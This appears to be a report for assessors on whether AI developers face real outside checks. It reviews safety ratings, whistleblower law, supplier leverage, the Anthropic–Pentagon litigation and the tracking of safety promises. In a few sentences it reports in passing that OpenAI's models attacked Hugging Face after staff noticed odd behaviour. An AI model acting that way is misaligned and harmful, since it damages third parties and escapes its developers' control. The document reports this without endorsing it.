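| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
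| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Letter grades make small differences in score look large. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The institute lists OpenAI's grade as a C in the scorecard but as a C+ in one place in the text. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed about a company.

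Governance makes up a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic's governance grade had been an F instead of a B, its overall score would have dropped by about half a point, to a C, and it would still have come second. An assessor should therefore read the governance grade separately.

One of the four governance indicators covers the company's structure and mandate, including whether its legal set-up has enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The other three cover whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good it is, and whether staff can in practice raise concerns without retaliation. Most of the indicators behind Anthropic's B are therefore about whether employees can speak up, not about its Long-Term Benefit Trust or its shareholders.

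The reviewers' evidence sheet also contains very little information on the structure of some companies. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, it contains only the words "For-profit company". It leaves out the Alibaba Partnership's power to nominate directors and Liang Wenfeng's reported 84% stake in DeepSeek. The sheet has more information on xAI. In May 2025, xAI was still describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and the public learned only later that it had given up that status.

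Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the survey. Not answering can lower a grade, because the institute's staff gave zero wherever they found no information when scoring whistleblowing policies. Returning the survey does not guarantee a good grade either, since Z.ai, a Chinese developer, returned it but skipped the whistleblowing questions and got an F for governance.

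A failing governance grade can therefore mean that a company has poor safeguards or that nobody could find out what safeguards it has. The reviewers disagreed about this. Some thought there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. An assessor using the seven tests would record most of these cases as "unknown".

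The grades also rest on evidence that the reviewers received before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, before METR's evaluators began working inside Anthropic, and before Anthropic's founders obtained their special share. Anthropic's B therefore doesn't reflect its current voting structure. The institute publishes two editions a year, and the last winter edition came out on 2 December 2025, so new grades may soon replace these.

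### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates a narrower thing, which is how well a company's published safety framework would manage risk if the company followed it. It has four criteria, which the Future of Life Institute also uses as the indicators in its safety frameworks domain:

- **Risk identification:** whether the company looks systematically for dangers, including ones it did not expect.
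- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it turns a general idea of acceptable risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a response.
- **Risk treatment:** whether it has safeguards for each danger and keeps checking that they work.
- **Risk governance:** whether someone clearly owns each risk, and whether there is independent oversight, a culture that supports safety and open reporting.

In July 2025 Time magazine reported SaferAI's scores as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. SaferAI rated none of these companies better than "weak". It updated its ratings in July 2026, so an assessor should take the current figures from its website.

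A score of 35% means the framework contains about a third of what SaferAI thinks good risk management requires. It does not measure the probability that the company will avoid a disaster, or the share of its promises that it keeps.

Different raters' scales are hard to compare. SaferAI's 35% for Anthropic in 2025 sounds like a failure, while the B− that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a year later sounds respectable. The framework had changed in the meantime, but the reviewers' letter grades also had no fixed percentage equivalents. When the two ratings agree, they don't count as independent evidence, because SaferAI supplied the institute with the indicators and much of the evidence, and only the grading was separate.

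The reviewers' comments on frameworks are more useful to an assessor than either scale, because several of them concern authority and show where a veto is missing or at least undocumented. Future of Life Institute reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI's framework does not define who decides. They also thought it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against executives' wishes.

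Even these comments need checking against other sources. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the advisory group, but the Safety and Security Committee can still delay a release.

Anthropic's framework grade shows how a rating can miss whether a company's commitments are durable. The grade was the highest of the nine, yet one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic could weaken a central promise and still rank first because the grade mainly reflects what the document contains. For an assessor who wants to know whether the framework binds the company, it matters more who can rewrite it.

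### What happened to Twitter's top ranking

Ratings of AI companies are too recent for anyone to know how well they predict a company's conduct after a change of leadership. Ratings of internet companies are older. Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that began at the New America think tank, published its first index in 2015. It scores internet and telecoms companies on what they disclose about privacy and free expression. Its researchers divide each indicator into smaller questions and give full credit for full disclosure, half for partial disclosure and none if they find no disclosure. Companies can comment before publication.

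The index's governance category covers matters such as whether the board oversees human rights issues and whether the company assesses the impact of its products. This category is more relevant to governance constraints than most of the AI indicators.

In April 2022, Ranking Digital Rights placed Twitter first among 14 large digital platforms. Elon Musk bought the company that October and became its sole director. Within about a week, he had dismissed roughly half the staff, including the entire human rights team. None of the policies that earned Twitter its ranking gave anyone the power to stop him.

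The ranking correctly showed that Twitter had published more than its competitors, and the researchers never claimed to predict what a new owner would do. But a reader who took first place as evidence of constraint would have been badly mistaken within six months. Twitter's shareholders had approved the sale, and an assessor could have learned more about the company's future from the merger agreement and share register than from its human rights disclosures.

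### Ratings as evidence of constraint

The AI Safety Index has the same weakness. Four of its 37 indicators (11%) are about governance, and only one (less than 3%) is about company structure. A more generous count would add the indicator on risk governance, two on outside testing and one on reporting serious incidents to governments, for a total of eight (22%). The rest cover matters such as watermarks, benchmark results and technical research. These are relevant to safety, but a company could do well on all of them even if no outsider could overrule it.

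The ratings also give little weight to some of the strongest checks on developers. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index and scored 18 in the transparency index, but it is based in France and subject to the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to withdraw a model from the market. Alibaba has a D− for governance, although Chinese regulators stopped its affiliate's share listing in 2020, two days before it was due. The US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and Anthropic's governance was not the cause.

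This is partly deliberate. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant American, European and Chinese rules, but only as background, because the purpose was to grade what companies do. Both indices also stopped collecting evidence before August 2026, when the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on models began. Mistral's low scores are therefore compatible with strong legal constraint. They suggest that being subject to the law had not made Mistral more open or led it to publish a safety framework before enforcement began.

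A high score is weak evidence of constraint because an unconstrained company could easily get one, just as it could easily publish a safety policy. A low score is a bit more informative, because a company with a powerful independent safety committee has good reason to mention it. But a low score is not evidence that legal checks are absent, since those exist whether or not the company mentions them.

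The order of the governance grades broadly matches what a closer look at special governing bodies would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with a trust or foundation that chooses directors, come first and second. xAI, now part of SpaceX and under Musk's firm control, gets a failing grade. This match is weaker evidence for the grades than it seems, because three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing, but an assessor with only ten minutes would still learn something from them.

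Transparency indices and company ratings are most useful for saving an assessor time. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence sheets and companies' survey answers, and the transparency index team publishes a report on each company. These contain policies, links and statements that would take weeks to assemble. The institute's survey has also produced information that was not available elsewhere, including details of Google's and Meta's internal policies. However, neither rater can verify most of what companies say. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

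### Whether ratings change what companies do

A rating could still be a check in its own right if companies made significant sacrifices in their decisions to improve their scores. The Future of Life Institute hopes for something like this and describes the aim of its index as "creating reputational pressure". Of the seven tests, a rater does well on independence because management cannot appoint or dismiss it, but it has no authority and sees only what companies choose to show. Whether a rating works as a check therefore depends on the consequence test, and on whether a bad score harms the company at all.

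There is good evidence that public comparison can lead companies to disclose more. The mean score in the transparency index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The eight developers scored in both editions all improved on the same 100 questions, by an average of 19 points. The 14 developers in the 2024 edition revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. OpenAI gained one point, while AI21 Labs gained 50 and published its first model card, a short document describing a model.

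Researchers searched for the information in 2023, whereas companies reported it themselves in 2024, so the figures reflect both real disclosure and better searching. There was also little sign that low scores in 2023 had shamed companies into disclosing more. Companies from the first edition scored only about one point higher in 2024 than newcomers did, and shaming should have produced a much larger gap. Asking companies to fill in a form may have mattered more than ranking them publicly.

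Bommasani and colleagues cite stronger evidence from outside AI safety. Lauren Kogen studied the 2018 edition of Ranking Digital Rights by reading its internal documents and interviewing people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded in 2022 that the ranking had clear influence and that campaigners could use such indices to apply pressure.

One study of face recognition had something close to a control group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested them about a year later, all three had narrowed the gap considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which had not been in the first test, still had large gaps. Publicity seems to have changed the products as well as the disclosures. But more accurate software is easier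 to sell, so the companies sacrificed little by improving it.

Later events in AI suggest that this kind of pressure is weak when disclosure becomes inconvenient. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The 2025 report on Anthropic repeats the same statement, that the information is proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged not disclosing answers to 30 questions, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33.

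Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that large companies want to avoid coming last but gain little from coming first. If so, a ranking can push the most secretive companies to disclose a little more, but it will not persuade a leading developer to reveal a valuable secret, let alone forgo a profitable release.

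Companies can also stop participating in the AI Safety Index. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the survey answers from five companies, including xAI, in the winter edition as a win for transparency. xAI did not answer in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta began answering and rose from sixth to fourth. There is no public evidence that not answering harmed xAI.

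### Working to the indicator

Companies can also raise a score without changing anything that matters. In 2025 the transparency index gave companies example answers for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM followed the format of the examples. This made IBM's answers easier to compare, as intended, but it also shows how closely a company will fit its answers to a scoring guide when it wants a high score.

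Companies may adopt only the governance measures that earn them credit, much as American employers responded to discrimination law by creating offices and procedures. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort". Some are easy, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai could do in a week. Others would require a real sacrifice from management, such as ending the OpenAI leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

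Because of this difference, an assessor can interpret a better grade by checking how the company earned it. Publishing a policy shows only that the company can write one. If the company instead gave an outside body a veto that executives had resisted, it has accepted a constraint, and the assessor should be able to read the body's new powers in a charter or contract.

### The raters' money and aims

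Unlike credit rating agencies, these raters don't appear to charge the companies they score. But they all have connections or goals that could affect their judgement.

Stanford's center has partnerships with Google and IBM. Google scored only 41, almost exactly the average, but IBM came first, which may look suspicious. Wan and colleagues report that the partnerships did not affect the scores. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Another, Rishi Bommasani, helped to write the EU's Code of Practice. The scoring rules are public and leave less room for favouritism than letter grades do, because other researchers can check each point against the company's report.

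The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for limits on AI development since at least 2023, when it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another records whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could oppose a ban and still accept strong outside control, so the endorsement indicator measures agreement with the institute more than it measures constraints on the company.

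Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute its largest known gift in 2021, in digital tokens worth about $665 million. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. His company xAI received an F, which suggests that his gift has not led the institute to treat it leniently.

Several of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. People with these views may grade the whole industry harshly, which is a reason to trust the companies' ranking more than their letter grades. Anthropic might score slightly higher because it shares many of the reviewers' concerns, though they sharply criticised its military work and its weakened commitment to pause.

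SaferAI promotes stricter risk management and has taken part in European work on AI standards. It judges companies against the practices it recommends, so a company that manages risk well in some other way might score poorly. Industry critics can fairly say that all three raters advocate more disclosure or more caution. But the companies also have an interest in how people describe their safety, and an assessor who excluded every source with an opinion would have too little evidence to work with.

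### From a grade to a question

A rating is most useful when readers look for the reason behind a low or high grade and investigate it further. For example, Google DeepMind received a C− for governance, and according to the accompanying recommendation, no document makes clear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

An assessor can record the authority test as "unknown" and then look for a body outside management with the power to stop a release. The first places to check are the latest version of Google DeepMind's safety framework and the charter of the risk and compliance committee that Alphabet created in October 2025. If either document gives such a body that power, Google DeepMind passes the authority test for releases, whatever its grade. If neither does, the assessor can ask the company and note the date and wording of its reply.

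## Pressure from employees, suppliers and customers

A developer depends on engineers to build its models, companies to supply its computing power and customers to pay for the results. Each group can threaten to withhold what it provides, even without a formal veto, which makes it harder to ignore than a bad rating. The threat is stronger when the developer would struggle to find a replacement.

### Leaving and refusing

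Employees can leave, refuse particular work or report what they know. In November 2023, OpenAI staff threatened to resign, which helped bring Sam Altman back.

The best-known refusal was at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Management had wanted the work and gave it up, so the refusal passes the use test. It did badly on durability because Google could drop the weapons pledge without its employees' consent, and did so in February 2025.

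Resignations can also weaken pressure from inside a company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though they would have complained most effectively had they stayed. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders learned something from his resignation that they could not otherwise have known, but OpenAI's management lost one of its more senior internal critics.

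Employees have the most power when their skills are scarce. That power may shrink as AI does more of the developers' research, because a company that needs fewer engineers is harmed less if they leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can warn the public only if they are free to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

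Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to stop using agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from talking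 to regulators. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy later that year.

OpenAI kept the clause while it was secret and dropped it within about a week of publication. Dropping it cost the company little money, so the episode is better evidence that publicity can free people to speak than that employees can stop a profitable decision.

### Whistleblower law in California and the EU

*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) connects the protections in SB 53 to concerns raised by staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The European Union has had a general Whistleblower Directive since 2019, and since 2 August 2026 the directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The California column below follows the statute's text archived by AGORA.

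| | California: SB 53 | EU: Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former employees |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, and attempts to hide them |
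| **To whom** | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | The company's internal channel or a public authority, such as the EU's AI Office. The public too, under certain conditions |
| **Remedies** | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees for employees who win | Interim relief and compensation under national law, and protection from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement |

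SB 53's whistleblower protections cover a narrow group. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report illegal conduct. The statute's definition mentions only employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the protections as covering "employees or contractors".

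An employee covered by SB 53 who sues for retaliation has to show only that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. However, SB 53's $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation, so a dismissed employee would usually have to bring the case themselves.

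SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. The EU directive does if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the whistleblower has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. But the directive works through the national laws of EU members, and it is unclear how much those would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the wording of whistleblower protections matters. OpenAI staff first noticed the models' odd behaviour in May 2026. To be protected, an employee who wrote to the attorney general then would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger met SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI was violating the law. The state later decided that even the attack was not reportable, so a cautious employee might well have said nothing. Under the European rules, which did not yet apply,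 a reasonable suspicion that OpenAI was failing in its duty to assess and reduce risk could have been enough.

American securities law also forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Anthropic and SpaceX both listed in 2026, so employees who believe either company has misled investors about safety now have a financial reason to report it.

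### Signs of a working channel

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. That may have changed since, but a year later the institute was still urging Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to publish theirs. SB 53 requires developers either to tell covered employees about their rights every year or to post a notice at work, but it does not require them to publish their whistleblowing policies.

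Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises SB 53 but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. The law requires a large developer to let covered employees report anonymously and to send them monthly updates on its investigation. The developer must also share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

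An assessor can look for several signs that a channel does more than satisfy the law:

- The policy names recipients outside the company and states that staff may go to them first. A channel that ends with the general counsel leaves management in control of the information.
- Reports reach directors who are independent of management. At Anthropic and OpenAI, an assessor should also ask whether the trust or the foundation sees them.
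- The company publishes how many reports it received, how many it upheld and what it changed. Among customers of the compliance firm NAVEX, the median in 2023 was about 1.6 reports for every 100 employees, mostly about ordinary workplace matters. At that rate a developer with 5,000 staff would get about 80 a year, so a count of zero would suggest that people don't know about the channel or don't trust it.
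- Exit and severance agreements carry no penalty for criticism. Former employees can confirm this, and a company that has nothing to hide can publish its standard agreement.

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. This will be the first official indication of whether anyone uses the law.

### Suppliers with shares but no votes

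After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Both hold non-voting Class N shares. Seven suppliers and chip-industry companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. An assessor who counted only votes would conclude that these companies have almost no influence.

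Suppliers' power comes from contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its suppliers' contracts govern when it can draw on the financing they have offered, which deliveries release the money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Broadcom is a supplier, a potential lender and a shareholder. Zinner notes that none of this shows that a supplier has used its rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

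A supplier has more leverage from money it can still withhold than from money it has already paid. Before the listing, Google had offered $20 billion of financing subject to conditions, and AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic put its chips to use. Their purchases turned $12.5 billion of this into cash they can no longer withhold. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, or $5.9 billion a month. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would cover about 20 months at that rate without any revenue. Suppliers therefore have less leverage over Anthropic, at least for now, than they would if it were short of cash.

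A cloud provider can also cut a customer off. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services suspended Parler, a social network, for failing to remove violent posts. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer, and Amazon would lose far more revenue by suspending Anthropic and would also damage its investment in Anthropic.

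Suppliers earn more when a developer trains larger models and serves more customers, and a developer with large bills has a reason to release its next model quickly. Supplier pressure is therefore more likely to discourage a delay for safety than to encourage one, unless the supplier fears a scandal or a lawsuit.

### Which contract terms outsiders can see

A listed company in the United States must file important contracts outside its ordinary business, and ordinary contracts on which it substantially depends. It can black out terms that it keeps confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

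| Often visible in filings | Often hidden |
|---|---|
| Total spending commitments, and roughly when they fall due | Prices and discounts |
| The size of a supplier's financing offer and its main conditions | Exact delivery milestones |
| A large supplier's shareholding and voting rights | Side letters and informal promises |
| The main text of contracts the company substantially depends on | Contracts the company treats as routine, including any right to suspend service |

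Cloud providers publish their standard terms, but a customer as large as Anthropic will have negotiated its own. The SEC's rule on disclosing deals with large shareholders applies to holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so it may not cover a supplier that holds only non-voting shares. OpenAI is private and doesn't file these disclosures, though its listed suppliers, such as Microsoft, disclose some of their side of the relationship.

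### The Pentagon as a customer

Business customers can switch to a competitor's model, but they mostly care about price, reliability and the security of their own data. A government customer can also punish a company that refuses its terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department used the models.

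In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

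Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The company told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It could therefore have lost much more in other business than the Pentagon agreement was worth.

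### Two designations and two courts

The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused a 2010 law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She cancelled the designation made under that law and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

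The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that the department planned to finish phasing out Claude by 30 September. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael said a week after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The designation under the second law did remain in force.

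On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the law applies even without a bad motive. Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered, but it shaped the behaviour of the new versions the department would need. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

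Both cases could continue for years. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's August ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, updated in October, lists only an earlier appeal, against Lin's temporary order in March. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

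### What the pressure pushed towards

The Pentagon pushed Anthropic for fewer limits on how the military could use AI. It got Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions and penalized the company for keeping the last two. An assessor who counted every powerful outsider as a safeguard would wrongly give Anthropic credit for this pressure.

The department has a serious case, because voters can hold an elected government, but not a company's chief executive, accountable for military decisions. Dario Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes those decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier. The dispute in court was about whether it could also punish a company for saying no.

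The department's conduct fits the republican idea of arbitrary power. In February Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and that nothing in the record addressed what milder measures the government had considered. But the D.C. Circuit's majority thought the department had ample support for its decision. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same treatment.

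Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. Outsiders can see this form of employee pressure, which in this case opposed the government's.

Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse, so the refusal does not show that anyone constrains management. The government's behaviour over the following months is better evidence of outside pressure. In February it punished Anthropic for placing too many limits on its models, and in June it used export controls to force two new models offline. Both interventions constrained the company, but only the second could have kept a dangerous model out of use.

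## Comparing safety promises with conduct

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new safety framework that dropped its earlier promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. The same day, the Pentagon issued an ultimatum over the company's two remaining limits on military use. Anthropic kept those limits, and no public evidence connects the ultimatum to the new framework. Because a company can keep one commitment and abandon another in the same week, each promise needs to be judged separately.

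### Building the record

For each promise, an assessor needs the wording, the date and the outcome, which takes five steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the text, including footnotes. Anthropic (2026) keeps past versions of its framework online, some with the changes marked, but other companies may overwrite theirs.
2. Note the trigger or deadline, and copy the verb. "We will" is a promise, while "we expect to" is a forecast.
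3. Find out what the company did and when, using model documentation, filings, testimony and news reports.
4. Class the result.
5. Note who made the decision and what it cost the company.

| Result | When to use it |
|---|---|
| **Kept** | The company did what it promised, on time. |
| **Late** | The company did it after the deadline. |
| **Rewritten before it applied** | The company removed or loosened the promise before the trigger or deadline arrived. |
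| **Broken** | The trigger or deadline arrived, the promise still stood, and the company did not comply. |

Many entries will have to stay "unknown", because the trigger has not happened or the evidence is private.

Some companies now have two frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). It said its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. The legal duty to follow a published framework may therefore not cover a company's most demanding promises, so an assessor should save both documents and note which one contains each promise.

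### When a company rewrites a promise

Companies have good reasons to revise safety frameworks, and most revisions are weak evidence of whether the framework binds them. A revision shortly before a model reaches a threshold is much more informative, because complying is about to become burdensome. Management also knows better than outsiders how close its models are to a threshold, so a sudden revision can be an early sign that one is near.

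For example, on 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and a new footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic therefore no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. In the record, the standard counts as "rewritten before it applied".

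This timing can be innocent, because staff often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they try to apply it. An assessor can check whether the new text is looser on the requirement that was about to apply, whether the company replaced the old duty with an equally demanding one, and whether anyone outside management had to approve the change.

A developer can also change a commitment after failing to meet it. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. The delay was trivial, and the company deserves some credit for volunteering it, but the extension made the commitment easier to meet.

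### What systematic studies found

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

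The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible. The commitment had three indicators, and none of the five companies that scored above zero satisfied all three, so together they earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or about 21%.

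Like the transparency index, these scores depend on what companies publish. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it kept its practices secret. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

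Wang and colleagues also could not establish whether the promises had changed the companies' conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the commitments better matched what the first group was already doing. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as proof and require companies to report their progress.

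The commitments made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul are easier to classify because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project followed their progress in a public tracker, and in March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and Mistral both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full one, so on public evidence they had broken the promise. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That objection is about how to score safety and does not excuse missing a deadline Mistral had accepted.

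OpenAI kept the promise without giving anything up. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the Paris summit, it pointed to a framework it had published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. If a company promises to do what it has already done, we can't tell from that promise whether the company would make a sacrifice.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a safety report with each significant new public model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first short report on 16 April. Google said the March version was experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. The report was three weeks late if an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release. Otherwise, Google kept its promise, but any company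 could then postpone its safety reports by labelling new models experimental.

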